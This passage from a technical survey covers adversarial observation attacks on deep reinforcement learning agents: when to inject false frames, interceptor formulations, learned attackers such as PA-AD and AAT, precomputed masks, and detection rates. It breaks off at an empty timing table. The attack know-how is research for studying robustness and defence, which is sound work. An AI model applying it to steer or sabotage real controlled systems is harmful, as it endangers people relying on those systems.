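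Their antagonist attack does not use the damage measure. Instead, a second agent, the antagonist, learns by trial and error, with the victim's reward, sign reversed, as its own. At each step the antagonist receives the true state and outputs a number p and a target action. If p is above 0.5 and the step budget has not run out, the interceptor injects a false state that should make the victim take the target action. Sun and colleagues tested the attack on Pong, Breakout and four simulated robots, whose steps last about four milliseconds.

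| Task | Critical-point attack | Antagonist attack | Lin's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| TORCS (car racing) | 1 step | not reported | about 80 steps |
| Pong | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Breakout | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Hopper | not reported | 1 | not applicable |
| Inverted pendulum | not reported | 2 | not applicable |
| Walker2d | not reported | 3 | not applicable |
| HalfCheetah | not reported | 5 | not applicable |

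Lin's rule does not apply to the robots because it needs a list of separate actions, while the robots' actions vary continuously.

The Atari counts are easy to misread because Sun and colleagues seem to count the injections needed to lose one ball, not a whole game. Six injections made up 9.0% of the steps in Pong, so the episodes had only about 67 steps, compared with around 1,250 in the full games that Kos and Song used. A game of Pong runs until one side has 21 points, so at two injections per point, a complete defeat would take at least 42. The 120 injections that Kos and Song needed work out to at most about six per point, much the same as for Lin's rule. Prediction still needed fewer injections in Pong, by a factor of roughly three.

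The result for the car is different because one crash ends the episode. A fall is similar for a hopping robot. The agent cannot recover from some states in these tasks, so an interceptor who can find a way to lead it into one needs very few injections.

*Minimalistic Attacks* (2019) describes an attacker who alters only a few selected frames of an Atari game, and only a few pixels in each, without knowing the network's parameters.

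### Learned timing

Li, Pan and Cambria (2022), in *Deep-Attack over the Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reduced the antagonist's choice to two actions, "none" and "attack". Their man-in-the-middle attacker is a DQN. When it chooses "attack", a standard method generates the false frame, so the DQN learns only when to attack.

Its reward is the average of two scores. The first is the share of injections that changed the victim's action, minus the share of steps attacked. The second is the share of the possible game score that the victim has lost. An attacker that attacks every step and always succeeds gets 1 − 1 = 0 on the first score, so its average cannot exceed 0.5.

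Li and colleagues used this measure to compare their attacker with Lin's rule and with injections spread uniformly over the game. They generated the false frames with projected gradient descent, which repeats the fast gradient sign method in small steps. In Pong, the learned attacker scored 0.98, Lin's rule 0.87 and the uniform attack 0.81. In Boxing, the scores were 0.92, 0.89 and 0.70. With frames from the plain fast gradient sign method, Lin's rule scored slightly higher than the learned attacker in Pong, 0.86 to 0.85. The learned attacker had trained on the same measure used in the comparison, so some advantage is unsurprising.

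In one Pong result, injections at 4% of the steps lowered the victim's average score to −11.4 points, while in another, injections at 56% of the steps lowered it only to −9.4.

The learned timing did not transfer well to other games. An attacker trained on Seaquest scored 0.04 in Pong, compared with 0.98 for one trained on Pong. An attacker would therefore need to train on a task close to the victim's.

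### A percentile and a quota

SHIFT, the 2025 attack by a different group, Sun and colleagues, uses an image-generating model to make its false frames, but its injection rule is simple. The rule ranks states by the difference between their best and worst Q-values:

ω(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a).

This looks like Lin's formula, but it measures expected return directly, without converting it to probabilities. For the actions worth 10.0 and 9.9, ω is 0.1, and for the actions worth 10, 10 and −10, it is 20. The formula still assumes that the interceptor can induce the worst action, and it depends on the Q-values being accurate.

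The interceptor sets the fraction ξ of steps that it may attack. With ξ = 0.25, it injects at step t if ω(s) is in the top quarter of the values seen so far and it has made fewer than 0.25 × t injections. Because the percentile adjusts to each agent's scale, nobody has to tune a threshold like β. The quota limits the total number of injections and spreads them out, but it doesn't optimize their timing. An interceptor that has made 25 injections by step 100 can make only about one every four steps from then on, however high ω(s) is. If it has made only 10, the quota allows 20 in a row.

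Sun and colleagues compared attacks that follow this rule, with ξ = 0.25, to attacks on every step. The table gives the average score of an ordinary, undefended DQN under attack by SHIFT-O, the version that lets the true state pass between injections. The last column is the drop in score from attacking 25% of the steps divided by the drop from attacking all of them.

| Task | No attack | 25% of steps | Every step | Share of the full damage |
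|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 | −20.8 | −21.0 | over 99% |
| AirSim (driving) | 40.3 | 20.8 | 9.8 | 64% |
| Freeway | 34.1 | 19.6 | 1.2 | 44% |
| Doom | 75.4 | 55.0 | −354.0 | 5% |

The Pong results match Lin and colleagues' 2017 finding that attacking a quarter of the steps can be enough. The results on the other tasks do not, and in Doom the sparse attack had very little effect. This is probably because an agent can often correct its mistakes if it gets true observations between the altered ones. In Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a busy road, a chicken that has stepped back can go forward again at the next true frame, whereas a player who misses the ball in Pong has already lost the point.

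Another version, SHIFT-I, did much more damage at the 25% setting and brought the Doom score down to −326. But the 25% counts only the frames designed to cause a bad action. Between those frames, SHIFT-I sends other generated frames instead of the true state to keep the sequence consistent, so the agent receives a generated frame at every step.

### Agents with a memory

*ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested how often an interceptor has to alter a frame when the agent has a memory. It attacked four Dreamer-type agents. Such an agent learns a world model, which predicts how its surroundings will change, and keeps an internal estimate of the current state, which it updates with each new frame. A false frame can therefore affect later decisions as well as the current one.

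This benchmark uses blind schedules, which alter every frame, every second, fourth or sixth frame, or one half of the episode. Zhang and colleagues ran them on four simulated control tasks and averaged the scores, where 1 is perfect, over perturbation bounds from 0 to 0.12. For R2-Dreamer, the most robust of the four agents, the average score over five kinds of calculated attack was 0.52 with every frame altered, 0.74 with every second frame, 0.93 with every fourth and 0.95 with every sixth. For comparison, the agent scored 0.95 with random noise on every fourth frame.

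So the memory did not make rare injections more powerful. Three true frames out of four were enough to correct the agent's internal estimate. A rare attack with better timing might still work, since these schedules, unlike Kos and Song's value rule, ignore how much is at stake when they inject.

Attacks on the first half of the episode lowered the agent's average score more than attacks on the second half, to 0.71 compared with 0.78 for the same agent. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to early errors that persist in memory. A simpler explanation is that an attack in the second half cannot take away what the agent has already earned.

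### When waiting gains nothing

*Inverting Self-Triggered Control* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026) studies attack timing without any false data. The attacker jams the link that carries commands to the motors, so the motors keep applying the last command that arrived. This attack targets commands rather than observations, but it isolates the question of when to strike because the attacker chooses only when to jam and for how long.

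The attacker, again a DQN, learned to destabilize three simulated systems with as little jamming as possible: a pendulum, a pole balanced on a cart, and a quadrotor drone moving in a vertical plane. Haroon and colleagues compared it with a greedy attacker, which predicts one time step ahead and jams for as long as it can whenever it expects the system to move further from balance.

Against a standard controller that sends a command at every time step, the learned attacker used the same approach on two of the three systems, the pendulum and the pole. It started jamming at the first time step of every episode and continued without a break. It needed 0.88 seconds of jamming to topple the pole, compared with 0.89 for the greedy attacker. On the pendulum it needed 1.14 seconds, compared with 1.08 for the greedy attacker, but it succeeded in every episode while the greedy attacker failed in 13%.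 Both systems fall over unless the controller keeps correcting them, so the attacker gains nothing by waiting for a better moment.

The quadrotor, by contrast, can fail by tilting too far or by drifting too far sideways or vertically. The learned attacker usually waited one time step and often split its jamming into more than one block. It crashed the drone every time with an average of 0.76 seconds of jamming, while the greedy attacker needed 2.07 seconds and succeeded in only 58% of episodes.

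Timing also helped the attacker against controllers that save bandwidth by choosing when to send their next command. One such controller for the pole left about a third of a second between commands on average. In a typical episode, the learned attacker let the pole drift for about 0.24 seconds and then jammed continuously until the pole fell. On average, it jammed less than half as much as the greedy attacker. On the quadrotor, however, a fixed on-off pattern beat the learned attacker against two of the three controllers of this type, apparently because the pattern happened to match the timing of the controllers' commands.

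## Treating the attack as a decision problem, 2018 onwards

Lin and colleagues used a rule of thumb in 2017 because there are too many possible attack schedules to search. An agent learning Pong also faces a vast number of possible action sequences, but reinforcement learning finds good ones without trying them all. From 2018, researchers applied reinforcement learning to the interceptor as well, which they could do because an interceptor facing a fixed victim policy is an agent in a Markov decision process.

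### The interceptor's own MDP

For the interceptor, the victim is part of the surroundings. The victim turns an observation into an action by a fixed rule, much as the environment turns an action into a next state. Russo and Proutiere (2019), in *Optimal Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Policies*, merge the two into a single MDP with these parts:

1. The interceptor's state is the true state *s*.
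2. Its action is the observation it delivers, *s~*, which it picks from a set B(s) of permitted states. Picking *s~* = *s* lets the true state pass.
3. The agent takes action *a* with probability π(a | s~), and the environment moves on from the true state. The probability of each next state is therefore P̄(s′ | s, s~) = Σₐ π(a | s~) · P(s′ | s, a).
4. An interceptor that wants to do as much harm as possible gets the agent's reward with the sign reversed: r̄(s, s~) = −Σₐ π(a | s~) · r(s, a).

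Because π and P stay fixed, the next state depends only on *s* and *s~*. This is the Markov property, which is all that standard planning and learning methods require. In the corridor with a bound of three cells, for example, "report 4" is an action that moves the robot from cell 2 to cell 1.

The interceptor may also want something other than harm. Russo and Proutiere suggest rewarding the interceptor for bringing the system into particular states, or for the energy the agent spends, which could make a controlled machine oscillate.

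Zhang and colleagues proved the same equivalence in 2020 for their state-adversarial MDP, which is an ordinary MDP with the set B(s) added. Let W(s) be the lowest expected return to which an interceptor can hold the victim, starting from state *s*. Then

W(s) = min over s~ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | s~) Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) · [r(s, a, s′) + γ · W(s′)].

The bracket adds the agent's immediate reward to the discounted worst-case value of the next state. The two sums average this total over the agent's action and the environment's response, and the interceptor picks the false state with the lowest average.

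To solve the equation, a program starts with any guess for W and repeatedly applies the right-hand side. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so at γ = 0.9 the error falls below 1% of its starting size after 44 rounds. Suppose the corridor robot loses 1 point for falling down the stairs and nothing else affects its score. With a bound of three cells, the program finds W = −1 in cell 1, where a report of 4 sends the robot down the stairs, and W = −0.9 in cell 2, one step further away. With a bound of two cells, it finds W = 0 in both, which confirms that no sequence of permitted reports gets the robot to the stairs.

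McMahan and colleagues extended the construction to attacks at any of four moments within a step. Each moment becomes a small step with discount γ^(1/4), so that four small steps discount rewards as much as one full step. The size of the resulting MDP is polynomial in the size of the original, so an attacker can compute the best attack in polynomial time or learn it from a polynomial number of samples.

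This guarantee, however, requires a table with a separate entry for each state. An Atari agent takes in 28,224 numbers, each with 256 possible brightness levels, so the number of possible inputs has about 68,000 digits. No program can store a table that large. For such tasks the interceptor has to use a neural network, as the agent does, and is no longer guaranteed to find the best attack.

Treating the victim as part of the environment also requires that the victim has stopped learning. If the victim has a memory, the interceptor's state must include the memory's contents. The defender's problem is harder. McMahan and colleagues show that when the attacker can alter observations and will adapt to whatever policy the agent uses, finding even an approximately best policy is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known method solves every case efficiently.

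### Adding a step budget

The recursion above allows an injection at every step. An interceptor with a step budget also needs to keep track of *k*, the number of injections it has left. Adding *k* to its state is a direct extension of the recursion by Zhang and colleagues. Let W(s, k) be the lowest expected return the interceptor can force from state *s* with *k* injections left. At each step it compares two numbers:

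Pass: Σₐ π(a | s) Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) · [r(s, a, s′) + γ · W(s′, k)]

Inject: min over s~ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | s~) Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) · [r(s, a, s′) + γ · W(s′, k − 1)]

W(s, k) is the smaller of the two, and the interceptor injects if the second number is lower. With no injections left, W(s, 0) is the agent's expected return without interference. A program can therefore compute the table for k = 0 first, use it to compute the table for k = 1, and continue up to the full budget.

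Suppose an agent is about to earn rewards of 5 and then 10, with no discounting. An interceptor with one injection can use it now, reducing the first reward by 3 without affecting the second, or wait and reduce the second by 10. The agent ends up with 2 + 10 = 12 if the interceptor injects now and 5 + 0 = 5 if it waits. A one-step rule that injects whenever the immediate damage is above 2 would inject now and do less than a third of the possible harm.

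The comparison amounts to putting a price on each injection. Passing keeps an injection that is worth

γ · (expected W(s′, k − 1) − expected W(s′, k))

at the next step, where both averages assume that the agent has received the true state. The interceptor should inject if the damage from doing so now, with k − 1 injections left afterwards, is greater than this price. In the example, the damage is 3 and the price is 10. If the interceptor had two injections, the price would be zero, because it could use only one at the second step anyway. It would inject both times and leave the agent with 2. And if the chance to do 10 points of damage only came up with probability *q*, the price would be 10*q*, so waiting would make sense only for *q* above 0.3.

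The rules from 2017 use a constant threshold in place of the value of saving an injection for later. That value changes with the state, the remaining budget and the time left. The rules also score each injection separately. In the corridor, one false report only delays the robot, but it makes a second one disastrous. The recursion accounts for this because it includes what the interceptor can do with the second injection in the damage from the first.

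### Steering an agent toward another goal

In *Sequential Attacks on Agents for Long-Term Adversarial Goals*, Tretschk, Oh and Fritz (2018) trained an interceptor to make an agent serve the attacker's goal, rather than to ruin the agent's performance. Their example is a self-driving vehicle that carries goods from a seaport to a sorting centre. By altering its sensor readings, an attacker might divert the goods to the attacker's own property.

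Tretschk and colleagues put a second neural network in front of the victim, a DQN that played Pong. The second network computes a small change to each frame and adds it before the victim receives the frame. They trained the two networks together as a single DQN with a new reward, but froze the victim's weights so that only the second network learned. After training, the victim still picks the action with the highest Q-value, but the altered frames shift the Q-values so that this action serves the attacker's goal.

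The new goal was to hit the middle fifth of the opponent's side of the screen, whether or not the opponent returned the ball. Eight victims, all expert players, earned about 100 points for this by accident over 40,000 frames. Under attack, they earned about as many as agents that Tretschk and colleagues had trained from scratch for the new goal. The interceptor could spread its change over the whole input, about 0.017 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, or four brightness levels. The change was visible but would not have hindered a human player. Larger changes gave less consistent results, probably because training became unstable.

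For comparison, Tretschk and colleagues tested a two-part attack adapted from Behzadan and Munir. A network trained for the new goal picked each action, and the fast gradient sign method then altered the frame to induce it. On five victims that Tretschk and colleagues had trained, the frames induced the chosen action 86% to 95% of the time, and the attack worked about as well as the joint one. On three victims from OpenAI, which had been trained for longer, the frames induced the chosen action only 49% to 61% of the time, and the joint attack did better. The network in the two-part attack picks actions as if all of them could be induced, while joint training can learn which ones the victim will take and rely only on those.

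The attack required gradients from the victim's network and access to the game the victim had trained on. Tretschk and colleagues trained the front network in nearly the same way as the victims, whose training had taken 80 million frames or more. If the owner updates the victim's network, the attacker has to train the front network again.

### Learning to minimize the return

Russo and Proutiere aimed to lower the agent's total reward. They focused on the black-box case, in which the interceptor sees only the states and the rewards it needs for its own objective. It learns by trial and error with DDPG, a training algorithm for continuous actions. The main difficulty is that each of its actions is an entire false state, so it has about as many actions to choose from as there are states.

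One remedy is to describe the state by a few features. Russo and Proutiere (2021) do this for Pong in *Optimal attacks on Reinforcement Learning policies*, a conference talk on the same work. Their program finds the centres of the ball and the two paddles, and a DQN selects which of these objects to move by one pixel, and in which direction. This leaves only a handful of choices at each step, but someone has to know the game well enough to pick the features.

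The learned attacks did more damage than gradient-based ones in Russo and Proutiere's tests, which included balancing a pole and landing a simulated spacecraft. Gradient-based attacks rank actions by how much the agent would earn if nobody interfered afterwards. Suppose an agent at a junction would earn 10 by going straight, 8 by turning left and 6 by turning right. An attack based on these values sends it right, so it earns 4 less. But if the left turn leads past a pit, where one more false observation would leave the agent with nothing, an attacker who plans ahead sends it left, and it earns 10 less.

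Russo and Proutiere also found a simpler way to learn the attack when the victim always takes the same action for a given observation. The value of a false state to the interceptor then equals the value of the action it induces, so two different false frames that both make the victim move the paddle up are equally good. If the interceptor can see which action the victim takes, it can learn the values of a few actions instead of the value of every possible false frame.

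In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) showed that an interceptor can exploit an agent that doesn't use a neural network. Their agent crossed a small grid with traps, using a policy that was stored in a table and was optimal for the undisturbed grid. An adversary that could report any neighbouring cell as the agent's position kept leading it into a trap, without end, and the agent lost 1 point each time. An agent that reads its position perfectly is still vulnerable to this kind of attack if it trusts every report.

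For larger tasks, Zhang and colleagues trained the adversary as a neural network. It receives the true state and proposes a change, which the program trims to fit the perturbation bound. The victim acts on the altered state, and the adversary receives the negative of the victim's reward. Training the adversary requires running the victim and recording what happens, but not access to the victim's gradients. They put "optimal" in quotation marks for this version because the network only approximates the best attack.

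They tested it on four simulated robots that earn reward for moving forward. The strongest earlier attack, Robust Sarsa, from their 2020 paper, learns a separate estimate of the value of each action and tries to induce the action with the lowest value. Under this attack, Ant, a four-legged robot, barely moved, and its average reward fell from 5,687 to 268. The learned adversary made Ant walk backwards, which lowered its reward to −872. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, the reward fell from 7,117 to 489 with Robust Sarsa and to −660 with the learned adversary.

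### A director and an actor

The learned adversary of Zhang and colleagues has to output a change to every number in the state. This is manageable for Ant, whose state has 111 numbers, but much harder for a game screen. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, divided the job between two programs. A director learns by reinforcement learning how the victim's behaviour should change, and an actor works out a false state that brings this about. They call the method PA-AD, for policy adversarial actor director. One step runs as follows:

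1. The director reads the true state. If the victim always takes its most likely action, the director names the action it wants the victim to take. If the victim chooses at random according to its probabilities, the director names a direction in which to shift these probabilities, such as "less left, more right".
2. The actor searches the permitted false states for the one that pushes the victim furthest that way. For a named action, it maximizes the gap between that action's probability and the highest probability of any other action. This is an ordinary adversarial-example problem, and the actor solves it with gradients and no learning.
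3. The victim acts on the false state, and the environment responds.
4. The director records the victim's reward with the sign reversed and updates its own policy.

In Pong, the director chooses among only six actions, while an adversary that draws the whole input itself must set 28,224 numbers. Sun and colleagues prove that the best director, paired with an exact actor, still makes the best possible attack. This is because the victim's expected return in any given state is the average of its actions' values, weighted by their probabilities. Shifting the probabilities in a given direction therefore either keeps lowering the return or keeps raising it. If a small push does harm, the largest permitted push in the same direction does the most harm, so the director only has to find the right direction. In practice, however, the actor finds its false states by approximation.

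The next table gives average scores of undefended DQN agents. The bound is the most an attack can change each pixel, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. "Best one-step attack" is the lowest score from four attacks that do not plan ahead, and "learned adversary" is the method of Zhang and colleagues, trained for the same number of steps as PA-AD.

| Game | Bound | No attack | Best one-step attack | Learned adversary | PA-AD |
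|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 0.001 | 96 | 52 | 94 | 19 |
| Pong | 0.0002 | 21 | −14 | 20 | −21 |
| RoadRunner | 0.0005 | 46,278 | 5,765 | 43,615 | 0 |
| Freeway | 0.0003 | 34 | 12 | 34 | 9 |
| Seaquest | 0.0005 | 10,650 | 2,337 | 8,152 | 2,304 |
| Alien | 0.00075 | 1,623 | 775 | 1,693 | 256 |
| Tutankham | 0.00075 | 227 | 26 | 202 | 0 |

The learned adversary, which in theory should find the best attack, had almost no effect in most of these games, and the best one-step attacks all beat it. The agent scored lowest under PA-AD in every game, though in Seaquest PA-AD's lead was far smaller than the variation between episodes. As with the first attacks on Atari agents, changes this small would be lost in an 8-bit image, so the interceptor would need to work inside the agent's software.

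The simulated robots have much smaller states, and there the learned adversary was a serious competitor.

| Robot | Numbers in the state | No attack | Random noise | Robust Sarsa | Learned adversary | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 11 | 3,167 | 2,101 | 794 | 636 | 160 |
| Walker2d | 17 | 4,472 | 3,007 | 1,336 | 1,086 | 804 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 7,117 | 5,486 | 489 | −660 | −356 |
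| Ant | 111 | 5,687 | 5,261 | 268 | −872 | −2,580 |

PA-AD's lead was largest on Ant, which has the largest state, as its smaller search would suggest. It lost to the learned adversary on HalfCheetah. PA-AD also needs access to the victim's network to compute its false states, while the learned adversary treats the victim as a black box.

### When planning is worth its cost

Planning helps most when the attacker needs several steps to set up the harm, as in the corridor, or when injections are scarce and a better opportunity may come later. It adds little when the action that does the most harm immediately also does the most harm in the long run. On Walker2d, the learned adversary improved on Robust Sarsa by 250 points, but scores under either attack typically varied by more than 500 points from one episode to the next. The Atari results show that planning makes an attack less effective if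 the attacker has not been trained well enough.

If the task is small, an attacker who knows the environment's probabilities and the victim's policy can compute the attack without any practice. Otherwise the attacker has to gather experience. Zhang and colleagues report the lowest score from many training runs, and they used hundreds of separate adversaries to test one victim with their full set of attacks. This is practical in a simulator, but an attacker with access only to the real system would have to practise on it, and the early attempts might alert its operators.

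Knowing the victim policy can replace some of this practice. Russo and Proutiere's interceptor uses the policy's gradients to decide which false states to try first, which speeds up learning. PA-AD uses the same knowledge to shrink the search. *Attacking and Defending Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Wang, 2022) assumes that attackers generally cannot access the training environment. Its attack is greedy (it picks the best-looking move at each step) and tries to lower the expected return without interacting with the environment. In tests on Atari games, it lowered the agents' scores further than earlier attacks did.

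### Learning from recorded attacks

The advantage-based temporal attack (AAT) is another attempt to reduce the practice an attacker needs, this time by learning from recordings of other attacks. In *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*, He, Yu and colleagues (2026) built it around a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models. They argue that earlier planning attacks choose each change without regard to the changes before it. AAT takes its own previous changes as input so that it can build on them.

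To train it, they recorded 40,000 episodes of attacks on the victim. The fast gradient sign method, random noise and three other existing attacks, including those of Lin and colleagues and of Kos and Song, contributed a fifth each. For a game like Pong, where an episode can last about 1,250 steps, this comes to as many as 50 million steps. The rest of the method works like this:

1. From the recordings, two networks learn to estimate how much harm a given change leads to in a given situation, and how much harm to expect there in general. The difference, A, is the advantage of that change.
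2. The program replaces A with A / (1 + λ|A|), which leaves small advantages almost as they are but never goes beyond 1/λ in either direction. With λ = 1, an advantage of 0.1 becomes 0.09 and an advantage of 10 becomes 0.91. This keeps a few wildly optimistic estimates from dominating.
3. The transformer learns to produce a change when given the recent states, actions and changes together with an advantage. It looks back over windows of 5, 10 and 20 steps, to pick up both quick reactions and longer trends.
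4. During the attack, another network predicts the highest advantage available in the current state. The transformer takes this number as its target and produces a matching change.

This method needs only one pass through the network to produce a change. In Pong, this took 1.6 milliseconds, compared with 5.3 milliseconds for the fast gradient sign method as He and colleagues ran it.

They tested AAT in white-box and black-box settings. In the black-box setting, the attacker trains its own agent on the same game, records attacks on that substitute, and uses what it learned against the real victim. The table gives scores averaged over four victims, each trained with a different algorithm. AdvRL-GAN, the closest competitor in the black-box tests, uses reinforcement learning to train an image generator.

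| Attack | Breakout, white-box | Breakout, black-box | Pong, white-box | Pong, black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 396 | 396 | 20.6 | 20.6 |
| Fast gradient sign method | 36 | 124 | −20.2 | 19.7 |
| PA-AD | 53 | 109 | −15.2 | −12.3 |
| AdvRL-GAN | 28 | 45 | −15.5 | −12.9 |
| AAT | 7 | 23 | −20.4 | −18.0 |

In white-box Pong, AAT could improve very little on the fast gradient sign method, which already made the victims lose nearly every point. But frames that this method computed on a substitute model hardly affected the real victims, while AAT still made them lose badly. AAT looks somewhat better in Breakout than it does overall. Across all their tests, He and colleagues put its improvement over earlier planning attacks at about 3%.

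PA-AD did worse than the fast gradient sign method in white-box Breakout, though Sun and colleagues found the reverse in their own tests. The two groups used different kinds of bound, and learned attacks are sensitive to how they are trained. A ranking from a single paper is therefore weak evidence of which attack is strongest.

In a football simulator, He and colleagues noticed that gradient-based attacks often made the player with the ball lose control of it, while AAT tended to make that player pass to an opponent, which helped the other team score.

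AAT is much less effective when it learns from recordings of weak attacks. To show this, He and colleagues trained it on 20,000 episodes in which the recorded attack had cut the victim's score by more than 80%, and then on episodes in which random attacks had cut it by less than 50%. In Q*bert, AAT cut a DQN victim's score from 17,891 to 237 after training on the successful attacks, but only to 5,021 after training on the weak ones. In Seaquest, training on the weak attacks let AAT lower the score only from 2,385 to 2,326. AAT can recombine successful attacks, but another method has to find them first.

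AAT has no step budget and alters every observation, which makes it easier to detect than its results on single frames suggest. He and colleagues ran two detectors on 1,000 false Pong frames from each attack. The detectors flagged 45% and 35% of AAT's frames, compared with 83% and 77% for the fast gradient sign method. A detector that flags 35% of false frames would miss a single injection 65% of the time, but if its misses are independent, the chance that it misses ten in a row is only about 1.3%.

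## What the attacker must read, write, know and compute, 2019 onwards

A transformer from He and colleagues can produce a false frame in 1.6 milliseconds, but that speed only matters if the attacker can get the frame to the agent. The first researchers to attack game-playing agents mostly took this access for granted, because their attacks ran in the same simulations as the agent and the game. They could read each state before the agent did, change any part of it, inspect the agent's neural network, try thousands of other frames on it and restart the game at will. An interceptor on a cable or a wireless link would have few of them. From 2019, several groups worked out which of these powers an attack needs. Teixeira and colleagues had already sorted attackers by what they read, alter and know, but an attacker who computes a new false frame at every step must also finish each one in time.

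### Frames the agent already holds

A single frame of Pong doesn't show which way the ball is moving, so Atari agents usually choose each action from the four most recent frames, which they keep in their own memory. Each new frame replaces the oldest. The network takes all four as input, so the fast gradient sign method, as Huang and colleagues applied it, computes a change for all four at once.

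Suppose an agent is about to choose an action based on frames 7 to 10. The method produces a change for each frame, but the interceptor can alter only frame 10 as it passes, because frames 7 to 9 are already in the agent's memory. The next decision uses frames 8 to 11, and the method calls for new changes to frames 8, 9 and 10, which the interceptor has already delivered. To carry out this attack as published, the attacker has to rewrite the agent's memory at every decision.

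Hussenot, Geist and Pietquin (2019) pointed out this problem in *Targeted Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents through Adversarial Observations*. They also noted that it can break the perturbation bound. Each frame appears in four successive stacks, and in some programs the changes to it accumulate, so a frame could end up as far as 4ε from the true one.

An attacker who can write to the agent's memory has little use for a carefully computed frame. Tekgul, Wang and colleagues (2021) note in *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* that such an attacker could simply overwrite the memory and ruin the agent's performance, so they let their own attacker read the memory but not change it.

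The problem affects many published results on Atari games, but not the usual tests on simulated robots, where the state is a single list of readings with no earlier observations attached.

The network's input is a stack of four frames, so an interceptor who can alter only the newest frame controls a quarter of the input at each decision. After four altered frames in a row, the whole stack is false, but the attacker chose three of those frames to influence earlier decisions. Hussenot and colleagues tested how much harm this weaker attacker can do. They computed the gradient for the newest frame only and left the previously altered frames as they were. They attacked a DQN and Rainbow, an improved version of DQN.

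In Space Invaders, the attack cut Rainbow's score by more than half at ε = 0.1 and reduced it to the level of random play at ε = 0.2. Both bounds are less than one brightness level on a scale from 0 to 255. If the bound applies to each pixel, storing the frame as an 8-bit image would round the changes away. Hussenot and colleagues also tried a bound on the total change to the frame, which lets the attacker alter a few pixels by whole levels, and those changes could survive the rounding.

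### Masks made in advance

Computing a new change for every frame may take too long, so Hussenot and colleagues also tried a constant mask, which the interceptor adds to every frame. To make the mask, the attacker watches one episode without interfering, computes the gradient for each frame, averages the gradients and scales the result to fit the bound. Hussenot, Geist and Pietquin describe the same method in a shorter paper, *Manipulating Neural Policies with Adversarial Observations*, where they tested each mask on five episodes.

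With a total change equal to one brightness level per pixel, the constant mask made Rainbow play Space Invaders no better than a random player. Reducing DQN to that level took about twice as much change. The constant mask had little effect when the bound applied to each pixel separately rather than to the total.

A constant mask can spoil an agent's play but cannot steer it, because it does not depend on what the attacker wants at a given moment. For steering, Hussenot and colleagues computed one mask for each action. To find the mask η for action *a*, a program minimizes the average of

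−log π(a | earlier frames + u, newest frame + η) + α‖η‖².

The logarithm term is small when the victim is likely to take action *a*, and the second term keeps the mask small. The variable *u* is random noise of up to 50 brightness levels added to the earlier frames. When the attacker uses a mask, those frames will already carry other masks, and the attacker can't know in advance which ones. Training with noise in their place produces a mask that works regardless of which masks the earlier frames carry.

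The training frames came from 25 episodes played by the victim and 25 played by the attacker's own policy. The attacker needs both kinds because a victim under attack will reach situations it would never reach alone. During the attack, the attacker reads the true frame, runs its own policy on it to choose an action, and adds the mask for that action to the frame.

Hussenot and colleagues tested the masks by using them to help the victim, steering a DQN toward the actions that Rainbow, a stronger player, would have chosen. In Space Invaders, HERO and Air Raid, more than 95% of the DQN's actions matched Rainbow's choices, and it scored about as well as Rainbow. This is harder than making an agent lose, because almost any disruption lowers a score, but raising it to a better player's level requires control of nearly every action.

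The masks were visible, though Hussenot and colleagues judged that they would not affect a human player. One mask changed some pixels by up to 75 brightness levels and left most of the picture almost unchanged. Its total size was equivalent to changing every pixel by about four levels.

They also steered an untrained DQN with random parameters, this time computing a new change for every frame. With a large enough bound, about 90% of its actions matched the attacker's choices, and it too reached Rainbow's scores.

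### One perturbation for all states

Tekgul and colleagues adapted the universal adversarial perturbation from image classification. This is a single small change that fools a network on almost any input, and they compute it before the attack.

1. The attacker copies the victim's network and records the states of one episode.
2. It keeps only the critical states. For each recorded state, it converts the network's Q-values to shares with the softmax function and measures their variance. It keeps the states whose variance is at least the average for the episode.
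3. It starts with an empty perturbation, *r* = 0, and goes through the critical states one by one. If adding *r* to a state already changes the victim's action, it moves on.
4. If the action stays the same, the attacker finds the smallest extra change that would alter it, adds this to *r*, and trims *r* to fit the bound.
5. After each pass, it counts how often *r* changes the victim's action in the recorded states. It stops when the share reaches 95% or it has used up its allotted number of passes.

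Step 4 uses DeepFool, which treats the network as linear near the current state. Suppose the Q-value of the victim's chosen action exceeds that of another action by *g*, and *w* is the gradient of the other action's Q-value minus that of the chosen action. The shortest step that closes the gap is (g/‖w‖²)·w. For an input of two numbers, with *g* = 0.6 and *w* = (1, 2), the step is (0.12, 0.24), which closes the gap because 0.12 × 1 + 0.24 × 2 = 0.6. Since a real network is not linear, DeepFool repeats the step until the action changes.

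Tekgul and colleagues made two versions. UAP-S has a different pattern for each of the four positions in the stack, while UAP-O adds the same pattern to every frame. In a stack that moves forward one frame at a time, each frame passes through all four positions, so UAP-S would again require the attacker to rewrite the agent's memory. With UAP-O, the attacker doesn't need to rewrite the memory or read anything during the attack, because the pattern never changes.

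The tests covered Pong, Breakout and Freeway, with agents trained by the algorithms DQN, A2C and PPO. At ε = 0.004, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, UAP-S cut every agent's score by more than half. At ε = 0.01, or about two and a half brightness levels, both versions ruined the play of every agent except the PPO agent in Freeway. On two simulated walking robots, the attacks needed a much larger bound, about 0.2. For these agents, Tekgul and colleagues copied only the part of the network that estimates a state's value, and a false state with a low estimated value does not always lead to a bad action.

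These perturbations apply to the network's input images, which are greyscale and 84 × 84 pixels. The agent's software makes these images from colour frames of 210 × 160 pixels. An interceptor on the video cable would have to alter the colour frame so that the conversion produces the intended perturbation.

Precomputation removes most of the work during the attack but does not reduce what the attacker must know. Hussenot and colleagues' masks and both universal perturbations are white-box attacks because the attacker needs gradients from the victim's own network.

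### How fast is fast enough

Tekgul and colleagues measured how long each attack takes in Pong on a workstation with a graphics card. The averaged-gradient attack in the table computes one perturbation from the first frames of an episode and adds it to every later frame.

| | DQN | PPO | A2C |
|---|---|---|---|
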